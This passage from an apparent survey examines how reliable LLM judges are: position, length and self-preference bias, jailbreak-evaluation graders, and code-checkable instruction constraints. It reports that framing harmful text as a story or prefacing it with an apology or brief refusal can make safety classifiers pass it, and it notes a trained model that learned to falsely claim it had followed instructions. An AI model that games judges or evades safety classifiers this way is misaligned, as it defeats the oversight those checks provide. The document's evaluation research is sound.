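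The standard correction is to judge each pair in both orders and count a tie when the verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did. This removes the advantage of position, but it doesn't produce a preference for the pairs with conflicting verdicts. Llama 3 8B would have a usable verdict on about a quarter of the pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, also recommends telling the judge to ignore the order, but swapping works even if the judge doesn't follow that instruction. Response order can't bias judges that grade one response at a time, which include most harm judges and those that use a constraint checklist.

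### Length

Length is harder to isolate because longer responses often contain more useful material. A judge that usually picks the longer response may be biased toward length, or the longer responses may be better.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines a common statistical correction for this, which estimates quality and the effect of length together. In a simple version, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

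P(A preferred) = σ(q_A − q_B + β(ℓ_A − ℓ_B))

where *q* is a response's quality, *ℓ* is its length, *β* is the strength of the judge's length preference, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The trouble is that many combinations of quality and bias fit the same verdicts. If a researcher adds *cℓ* to the quality of every response and subtracts *c* from *β*, every predicted probability stays the same. More comparisons of the same kind will not help. The researcher needs an assumption about the size of the bias, or outside evidence such as human labels or long and short versions of the same response.

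*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested 15 judges and found a strong length bias in cheap models and none in frontier ones. So the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that judges systematically prefer longer responses is too broad for current models. One of the book's remedies, cutting all responses to a fixed length, can remove the sentence that breaks a constraint or the step that makes an answer dangerous. It also makes a word limit impossible to check.

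### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. Higher scores alone don't establish self-preference, because the judge's own responses may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier studies in *Beyond the Surface* and propose using "gold" judgments as a stand-in for true quality.

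Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a better reference for instruction-following by using 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Twelve models responded to the prompts and then judged the responses, one constraint at a time. The researchers measured how often each judge marked broken constraints as met, then divided this rate for the judge's own responses by its average rate for unrelated models' responses. At a ratio of 1.30, a judge that overlooks 20% of unrelated models' failures overlooks 26% of its own.

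| Judge | Accuracy on single constraints | Self-preference ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 1.47 | 0.48–2.53 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 89% | 1.30 | 1.11–1.48 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 1.30 | 0.81–1.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 1.08 | 1.02–1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0.98 | 0.64–1.32 |

Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those for Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant. GPT-5 had the widest interval, probably because it breaks few constraints and so has few failures of its own to overlook.

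The judge may not be favoring itself. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that grading an answer partly means answering the question again. A model that misreads an instruction when it responds will probably misread it the same way when it judges, which would raise the ratio without any favoritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also identify a confound in existing experiments and report that correcting for it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

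Another explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that judges favor text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues found less support for this, because self-preference in their data was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognize its own writing, and to length, than to how predictable the text was to the judge.

If judges favor their own answers because they recognize them, disguising the writing should help. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they removed the differences in style more completely. Using a judge from another company keeps a model from judging its own answers. But Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favor related "student" models, so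 checking the company name is not enough.

Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in checklists. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced it but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with about 48,600 criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100 relative to a majority vote of models, not people. Self-preference was comparatively low on HealthBench's instruction-following criteria and higher on communication and emergency referrals.

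### An apology in front of a harmful answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant tested how several surface features affect judgments of harm. Specialists wrote 576 prompts about five types of harm, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of responses, half of them about child sexual abuse. Eleven judge models, all from 2024 or earlier, rated which response in each pair was safer or marked the pair as a tie.

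In a tie-detection test, the judge compared a response with a copy that began with a short apology but was otherwise identical, so the correct answer was always a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the copy with the apology won minus the share in which the original won. In a more realistic test, the judge compared responses from two different models. The researchers then put an apology in front of all responses from one model and measured how many points its win rate rose. They tested position in the same way, where a positive figure means the judge favored the first response.

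| Judge | Apology, identical content | Apology, two models | Position, two models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

The widely quoted 98% comes from the tie-detection test (the paper's abstract gives 98%, its table 97%). This figure overstates the practical problem because the two responses differed only in the apology. When the responses also differed in other ways, the largest effect was 15 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similarly safe models.

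People labeled only the original pairs, so the experiment does not show how they would react to the apology. Some might also pick the apologetic copy rather than call a tie. If so, part of the effect would be a preference that the judge shares with people, though the study counts it as a mistake.

Making a response wordier without changing its meaning changed win rates by at most two points. In the tie-detection test, most judges that were affected by the extra words favored the shorter version. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that earlier studies found a preference for length partly because their longer responses also contained more information.

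Agreement with people was a poor guide to robustness. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of the 11 judges but a strong apology bias, while Command R Plus was unaffected by the apology but tied for the lowest agreement. A judge that often calls ties would get results like Command R Plus's, because it would do well when a tie is correct but miss many cases where people prefer one response.

The researchers also tested three panels that decided by majority vote. The most robust combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because the last two had opposite position biases. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, and its 70% agreement with people was close to the best individual score. But apology and position still affected its decisions. The result also somewhat overstates the panel's performance, because the researchers chose its members using their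 scores on the same tests. A panel can cancel only the biases its members don't share, and ten of the 11 judges favored the apology in the two-model test by at least one point.

### The same answer told as a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of the whole response. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who hadn't seen the original labels then labeled the rewrites, and the new labels matched the originals for at least 99% of responses in every style. Four safety classifiers labeled both the original responses and the rewrites. The table compares their results on the original responses and the stories.

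| Safety classifier | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed as a story | False positives, original | False positives as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The first three classifiers became more lenient with stories, missing more harm but also raising fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. HarmBench's 12 additional misses are unlikely to be due to chance, but WildGuard's five could be. Much of this change doesn't show up in overall accuracy. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because fewer false alarms partly offset its extra misses.

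Some changes of style reduced accuracy, but all four classifiers were slightly more accurate on bulleted lists, perhaps because a list makes separate harmful steps easier to detect.

### What remains with newer harm judges

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, leaving the original text unchanged. They also had most of the judges label the original responses three times to measure noise. The table gives the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe" after two of the nine additions: a brief refusal that leads into the harmful text, and a claim that the text is for teaching.

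| Judge | Noise | Brief refusal first | Claim of teaching use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most judges barely reacted, so the apology effect no longer applies to harm judges in general. It persists in particular models, each with its own weak point. Repeating the judgment doesn't help much either. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the 19.9% fell only to 18.2%.

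A shorter, content-only prompt helped far more. It asked only whether specific, convincing and actionable harmful content was present, and it cut the effect to about a twelfth of its size. The general prompt had already instructed GPT-4o-mini to judge content instead of tone, and had warned that a refusal followed by harmful detail is still unsafe. GPT-4o-mini could evidently recognize most of the harmful content when asked about it directly.

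A refusal or a claim about teaching adds a statement, so it arguably changes more than style. Additions that changed only the tone had much smaller effects, reversing 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Some additions made judges stricter. When a disclaimer was added, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful responses that it had previously missed and still flagged all the ones it had caught before.

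Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts, and the researchers count 90 as confirmed errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labeled a response a refusal although it contained harmful content. The check is less informative about LLM judges because 51 of the 100 verdicts came from a simple keyword filter. The study used small and mid-priced general models, so it doesn't show how the most capable ones would do.

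### Translation, paraphrase and layout

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether judges give the same verdict on a response in English and in five other languages. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses, 300 to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions and 56 to requests about violence and other overt harms. Google Translate translated them into the other languages. The table shows how well each judge agreed with itself across the six languages on the question "Is the response safe?"

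| Judge | Advice: same label | Advice: alpha | Violence: same label | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.46 | 95% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | – | 85% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.76 |
| Command A | 99% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 0.51 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.75 |

The researchers conclude that judges are more reliable on violence than on advice. Measured by alpha, this is true of every judge with a figure for both. But four of the six judges repeated their label more often on advice than on violence. They called nearly all the advice safe, so the test can't show whether they would recognize unsafe advice consistently. The same limitation applies to Command A's refusal labels in this study.

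The difference between the two subjects is clearer when the judges are compared with each other, because both measures then show more agreement on violence than on advice. In English, pairs of judges agreed on safety for 92% of the violence responses (alpha 0.60) and 74% of the advice responses (alpha −0.04). Much of the disagreement on advice comes from Claude Haiku 4.5's stricter definition of "safe".

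For the advice responses, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write ten variations of each. Alpha for safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 across judges. But some variations changed more than the wording. One made the endorsement stronger, and another made it more cautious. A confident recommendation to grant a loan may be less safe than a hesitant one, so a judge that changed its verdict could be right both times. Translation can also change meaning, and *Fairness or Fluency?* notes that judges tend to give lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

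None of these figures measures agreement with people, because the study has no human labels.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, applied the same kinds of edits to harm judging and essay grading. They measured how often four judges gave the expected verdict. The judges mainly answer yes or no on HarmBench and FORTRESS, a set of security-related requests, and grade the essays from 1 to 6.

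| Change to the text | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Spacing or indentation | 56% | 78% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |

Dev and colleagues describe the judges as robust when judging harm but fragile when scoring essays. However, the judges' score on essays was already low before the text was changed, and a six-point scale offers more ways to miss the expected answer than a yes-or-no question. Dev and colleagues also write that changing the layout lowers the judges' scores more than paraphrasing does, which is true for HarmBench and the essays but not for FORTRESS. These differences are weak evidence because each data set has about ten items, so a single item can move a judge's score by ten points.

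### Comparing the two judgments bias by bias

Few of these experiments test the same feature on both instruction-following and harmfulness. Much of the evidence on position and length concerns general answer quality, which is only a rough substitute for instruction-following.

| Surface feature | Instruction-following or general quality | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Large for some current judges, small for others | Up to 29 points of win rate with 2024 judges |
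| Length | Strong in cheap judges, absent in frontier ones | At most 2 points when the meaning stays the same |
| Self-preference | Usually above 1 on checkable constraints, but rarely significant | No direct test in these studies |
| Polish or style | Misled many older judges | Story style hid harm from some classifiers |
| Apology or brief refusal | No direct test in these studies | Strong in some judges, negligible in others |

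Self-preference is the largest gap in the evidence on harmfulness. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged its own responses and gave all the advice the same safety label in all six languages. This could reflect self-preference or a lenient standard. Having it also judge a second model's responses would have helped separate these explanations.

Style can mislead judges on both instruction-following and harmfulness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges put completeness, politeness and formatting ahead of correctness or safety. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, polish made the wrong output look like the one that followed the instruction. Any influence of polish is an error when judging whether a response meets a word limit, but it can be partly legitimate when judging harm, because a well-written phishing email is more dangerous than a clumsy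 one. Experiments on harm therefore have to hold both the topic and the usefulness of the content constant.

An apology could make a judge rate a response as safer but worse at following the instruction, because apologies usually signal a refusal. If a complete phishing email opens with an apology and the judge mistakes it for a refusal, the judge will wrongly call the email safe and may also wrongly mark the instruction as not followed. Researchers could test this by asking the judges used by Zhou and colleagues a second question about the same edited responses.

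## Audits of harm judges in red-team evaluations

In a red-team evaluation, researchers try to make a model produce harmful output, often with attacks (also called jailbreaks) that get around its refusals. A judge reads the responses, and its verdicts determine the attack success rate. Attacks often produce garbled, evasive or half-compliant text, which is harder to judge than a plain refusal or answer. An attack may also make thousands of attempts, and one mistaken verdict of "harmful" among them is enough to count it as a success.

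### Near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

The most critical audit of these judges, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), concludes that on average they do only slightly better than a coin flip. The researchers sent 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They sent the requests directly and with four attacks (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR).

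This produced far more responses than people could read, so the researchers screened them with another judge, a fine-tuned model called StrongREJECT that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. People read only the responses that scored above 0.5. The researchers labeled 2,370 of these themselves, and annotators on the platform Labelbox labeled another 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels on whether a response was harmful.

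People rejected most of StrongREJECT's flags. Of the 6,642 responses, they called 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

The researchers then tested four other judges against the human labels: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

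A judge can have low accuracy because its cut-off between "safe" and "harmful" is in the wrong place, even if it ranks responses well. The researchers checked for this with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses at random has 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 0.64 for the GCG attack, so moving its cut-off would not have helped much.

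The researchers attribute the result to three differences from the material on which developers usually validate judges: attacks distort the text, models differ in style, and some harms are subtler than others. The first explanation fits poorly with the responses to direct requests, which no attack had distorted but which were among the hardest to judge for Llama 3.1 8B. The screening step explains more of the result.

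### What screening does to the accuracy figure

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90 of these along with 90 harmless ones. It is right about 900 responses, or 90%. If people then label only the 180 flagged responses, the test leaves out the 810 harmless responses that the judge correctly cleared. A second judge is then tested on only those 180.

| Judge | Correct on all 1,000 | Correct on the 180 flagged |
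|---|---|---|
| First judge, which did the flagging | 90% | 50% |
| Second judge, same errors | 90% | 50% |
| Second judge, same error rates but independent errors | 90% | 90% |

A judge that is right 90% of the time overall can therefore be right on only about half of the flagged responses. The 53% and 57% figures don't estimate these judges' accuracy across a whole red-team evaluation, where most responses are refusals or other easy cases.

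But the last row shows that screening produces this result only if the second judge shares the first one's errors. If the four judges' mistakes had been unrelated to StrongREJECT's, they would have cleared most of the harmless responses it had flagged. The audit is good evidence for the narrower claim that once StrongREJECT has flagged a response, these four judges add little information about whether the flag is right.

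Other tests support this reading. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on two sets of human-labeled responses. On 400 responses to five attacks, including refusals, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time. The same classifier scored 45% and 58% in the screened pool. A version of StrongREJECT that prompts a general model with a rubric was right 89.5% of the time on the 400 responses.

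The second set contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and no outright refusals. StrongREJECT still scored 93.0%, so removing refusals isn't enough to bring a judge's score close to chance. The low scores appear when the harmless responses in the test are ones that a judge has already misclassified as harmful.

Only 73 of the responses in the second set were successful attacks, so a judge that never flagged anything would score 78% on accuracy. The prompt from JailbreakBench scored 85.5%, but the published rates imply that 30 of the 85 responses it flagged, more than a third, were not successful attacks.

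Mu's figures may somewhat overstate how well the evaluators perform. The first set contains responses from older models such as Vicuna 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and these responses may be closer to the HarmBench classifier's training data. Each of the two sets also came from the same team as one of the six evaluators, and that evaluator may reflect the team's idea of a successful attack.

### Which judges, and which kind of harm

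All four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are specialized safety models from 2024. The researchers excluded proprietary models, partly because submitting harmful text for judgment often got accounts suspended. The audit therefore provides no evidence about how well frontier general-purpose models judge harm, although the paper makes its claim about "LLM judges" in general.

Annotators were also told to mark a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would not run or its instructions would fail. This broad definition should have led people to confirm more flags, but they still rejected 78% of them, so it probably does not explain their disagreement with the judges.

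The line between the second and third levels of the five-point scale is a more likely source of confusion. A response that "provides incomplete information" is an indirect refusal and counts as harmless, while one with "incomplete instructions" is partial compliance and counts as harmful. Some of the false positives may be responses near this line.

A standard of usable harm would lower the success rates further, because earlier work found that harmful-sounding but useless answers often mislead judges.

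### Shared errors and panels of judges

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a panel could outvote them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this with a concordance score,

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and *p* is the share of judges that call a response harmful. With four judges, S is 1 when they are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still consistently disagreed with people. Averaging their scores did not produce a clear relation to the human ratings either.

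The researchers built a data set called JudgeStressTest from the 971 responses, out of 2,746 in balanced data, that at most one of the four judges got right. Four judges that were each right 55% of the time, with independent errors, would have produced only about 660 such cases. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all misjudged. Independent errors would have left that accuracy unchanged, but for one judge it fell to 17%.

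The screening makes shared errors look more common than they are across all responses, because a harmless response entered the pool only if StrongREJECT wrongly flagged it, and similar models are likely to make the same mistake. But flagged responses determine the attack success rate, so a panel helps least with the responses that matter most to that measurement.

Judges also often disagree with each other. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, found that different judges' verdicts on individual responses correlated only moderately. They warn against treating one judge's attack success rate as the truth and report their own results under several judges. Readers can then see whether a result depends on the choice of judge, but not whether all the judges make the same mistake.

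The second data set from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ReliableBench, keeps only requests whose responses are easy to judge. On the 41 requests kept from the original 100, the judges' average accuracy rises to 70%. The researchers chose these requests based on the judges' accuracy on them, so accuracy on new responses would probably be lower. Dropping the other 59 also changes what a benchmark measures, because a model could be vulnerable to the subtle harms that are difficult to judge.

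### Correcting an attack success rate

Evaluations usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied this success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flags that people confirm. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

Best-of-N is especially exposed to false positives because it makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge that wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless responses has a 76% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such responses. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 1.4% for one judge on the 20 hardest prompts of its test, where almost all recorded successes were false.

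*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, a single flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, and a set of ten has a 92% chance of including at least one harmful response. However, errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer may also flag similar answers to that request.

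Multiplying by precision also ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. At the level of single responses, the full correction is

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

where recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. In the example with 1,000 responses, the judge flags 18%, half of its flags are right, and it catches 90% of the harm. Correcting for precision alone gives 9%, while the full correction gives the true 10%. The difference is small here only because recall is high. As with the enriched samples described earlier, researchers can't estimate recall unless people also label some of the responses that the judge cleared.

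### Judges that miss most of the harm

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found that correcting by precision would be almost useless for some judges. She combined each of 100 harmful requests with nine types of attack and gave the resulting 900 prompts to two small models. Eight judges then labeled every response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows six of the judges.

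| Judge | Complied, Qwen 2.5 7B | Complied, Gemma 3 12B | Not refused, Qwen 2.5 7B | Not refused, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

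The judges differ moderately on how often a model failed to refuse, but far more on how often it complied. The first three labeled most compliant responses "evasive." That category covers responses that deflect into fiction or an educational overview without harmful detail, and the small judges seem to have applied it based on fictional style even when the harmful detail was present. Among responses to fictional framings, Gemini labeled 41 as compliant across the two models, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labeled none of those 41 as compliant.

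Llama 3.1 8B flagged nine of Qwen's responses, and Gemini agreed with eight of these flags, so its precision against Gemini is 89%. The corrected compliance rate is therefore 0.9%, compared with Gemini's 16.9%. Overall agreement also hides the problem. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini on 78% of Gemma's responses without calling any of them compliant, because most were refusals. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, which takes no extra work and would have revealed the missing category.

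These comparisons use Gemini rather than people as the reference. In a separate check, four volunteers labeled samples of the responses. With the samples weighted to match the full sets, the volunteers found compliance in 27% and 28% of responses, while Gemini found it in 17% and 15% on the same items. The samples are small (equivalent to 59 and 33 random responses), but the results suggest that Gemini also reports too little compliance and that Claude Opus 5 is closer to people. Bin Safi didn't test safety classifiers or a plain choice between harmful and harmless, so the collapse may depend on having an "evasive" category.

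*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a human check in which the automated grader missed more successful attacks than it falsely flagged. One annotator, who did not see the grader's verdicts, labeled 618 responses, most of which the grader had found difficult, and called 494 of them successful attacks. The grader had flagged 402 responses, including 60 false alarms, and missed 152 attacks, for a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69. The researchers state that these figures describe the sample and not the full set of responses. The headline of *A Coin Flip for Safety* should have carried a similar caution. Errors on hard cases had a limited effect on the totals, since substituting the annotator's labels raised attack success by no more than six percentage points for any safeguard.

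A judge's failure to flag harmful responses can matter more when a result depends on a threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a ranking by the research organization FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one field. If a judge missed a fifth of the harmful responses and raised no false alarms, an attack would need a true success rate of about 94% to count as universal.

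### Grader errors found by laboratories

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used a test based on StrongREJECT, with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses marked as failures, OpenAI attributed most of this gap to errors by the automated grader.

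The grader's typical error was to mark a tactful redirection as compliance. One prompt came from a landlord who wanted to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities without admitting it. Sonnet 4 replied that it would not give advice on discrimination, and the grader passed this response. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria such as credit history and added that the landlord must apply them to everyone, but the grader failed it. In another case of this error, a model answered a request for free video downloads by listing only legal sites.

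The grader made such errors about every model, but more often about the Claude models. If it had been wrong equally often about every model, it would still have ranked them correctly, but it penalized a style of refusing. The scoring method also gave false positives more weight, because it averages only the tenth of jailbreak attempts graded most harmful, and a harmless response wrongly marked as harmful is likely to be among them.

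OpenAI's account is credible partly because the correction favored a competitor. But it gives examples instead of an error rate, and reading apparent failures can reveal false positives but not harmful responses the judge missed. After the review, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly easier to jailbreak, which was the main finding about OpenAI's older models.

In Anthropic's half of a joint evaluation with OpenAI, a Claude-based agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each company's models, plus 250 longer ones, and Claude Opus 4 scored the results. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, write that automated scoring of such conversations is "not completely reliable". They found the scores most consistently reasonable for high-stakes misuse, such as help with terrorism. This suggests that extreme harm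 is easier to judge than behavior such as flattery, but the finding is their impression from reviewing results, not a measured rate of agreement. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models being scored, and hiding the models' names doesn't rule out self-preference.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, would make such problems easier to see. It asks developers to state whether they validated an automated grader against people, against another grader or not at all, and to report the level of agreement. If people did the validation, developers should also report their number and qualifications.

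### Comparable tests of instruction-following judges

The tests of instruction-following judges described earlier partly resemble these audits. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues had people or scripts check the constraints in every response, regardless of any judge's verdict. Their results therefore include both the violations a judge missed and those it reported wrongly. The screened pool in *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't allow both counts for StrongREJECT. But the models that wrote the IF-RewardBench responses were not trying to fool a judge.

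He et al. saw the effect of such pressure when the model they were training learned to claim that it had followed all instructions. This is similar to a red-team attack that counts as successful because the judge wrongly labels a response harmful. They did not measure how often judges wrongly accept such claims across models and methods.

LLMBar's adversarial pairs most closely resemble the screened pool, because Zeng and colleagues selected them for errors made by ChatGPT-based judges. GPT-4 did much better on these pairs, and newer judges did better still, so a stronger judge can do fairly well on a pool selected for another judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves open whether the same is true of harm, but researchers can test this by running current general-purpose models on the 971 human-labeled responses in JudgeStressTest.

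## What a program can check without a judge

The phishing request from the start of the report sets four constraints, and a short program can check two of them without a judge. It can count the email's words and search for "urgent", and it will return the same result every time. Constraints like these are called code-checkable constraints. The other two, that the email pose as a bank and ask for a password, are harder to check without reading the email.

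### How IFEval works

The best-known test set of this kind is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts covering 25 types of constraint, including a minimum number of words, an exact number of bullet points and a ban on commas. Its developers attached one to three constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then edited the results by hand.

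Every type of constraint has its own function, a piece of code that reads the response and returns true or false. For "at least 400 words", the function counts the words in the response and compares the total with 400. The number is a setting, so the same function can check for 200 words or 900. The strict score is the share of constraints for which the function returns true. A harsher version is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint.

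The strict check can fail a response that a person would pass. For example, if a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the match. The loose score therefore applies the same check to eight versions of the response: the original, and versions without the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any version does. This fixes the cake example but can also pass responses that break the instruction. A 55-word response passes a 50-word limit if its first line has eight words, because removing that line leaves 47.

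In a 2023 test, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, so about a tenth of its strict failures passed when the program was more tolerant. The test's developers acknowledge that very few instructions can be verified completely objectively, even among those they chose for being easy to verify.

### Where the rule and the request come apart

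A program can also pass a useless response. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, give the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. A program that searches for the brackets will accept the literal text "<<title>>", which has the required format but doesn't give the user a title.

A check on the output also can't distinguish a model that obeyed a rule from one that would have done the same thing without it. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested 12 models on coding tasks with rules on matters such as code style and tool use. They identified rules that go against what models do by default, partly by running tasks without the rule. All 12 models did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on these rules than on the full set.

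A program can't check other constraints at all. The IFEval paper gives "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard. One IFEval prompt asks the model to repeat the request word for word and then give a funny name for a new time zone. The program checks the repetition, but not whether a name like "Timey-Wimey 5:28" is funny.

Many constraints have one part that a program can check and another that needs a reader. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abstract that must have at least 100 words. A language model first finds the abstract within the response, and a program then counts its words, so an extraction error can make the verdict wrong. *LIFT* (2026) has a constraint that asks for a list of artists who created variations on the painting series *Dogs Playing Poker*. A program could detect a list, but *LIFT* uses an LLM judge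 because someone has to decide whether the artists belong on it.

Instructions about process are also difficult to check from the output alone. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a model told to "read each file individually" can ignore this and still produce the same text. Checking such an instruction requires a record of what the model did. Huang and colleagues kept a record that included the commands each model ran and the files it changed.

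### Newer sets of checkable constraints

By 2025 IFEval had become too easy, with many leading models scoring above 80%, including some very small ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint, so in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) they introduced IFBench, which has 58 new ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every *n*th word in French. They added these to 300 requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

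The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the old constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. But the new constraints are also harder, which alone would lower the scores. A training experiment gives better evidence of overfitting. Some models were trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20. They consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range as the test, even though the type of constraint was identical.

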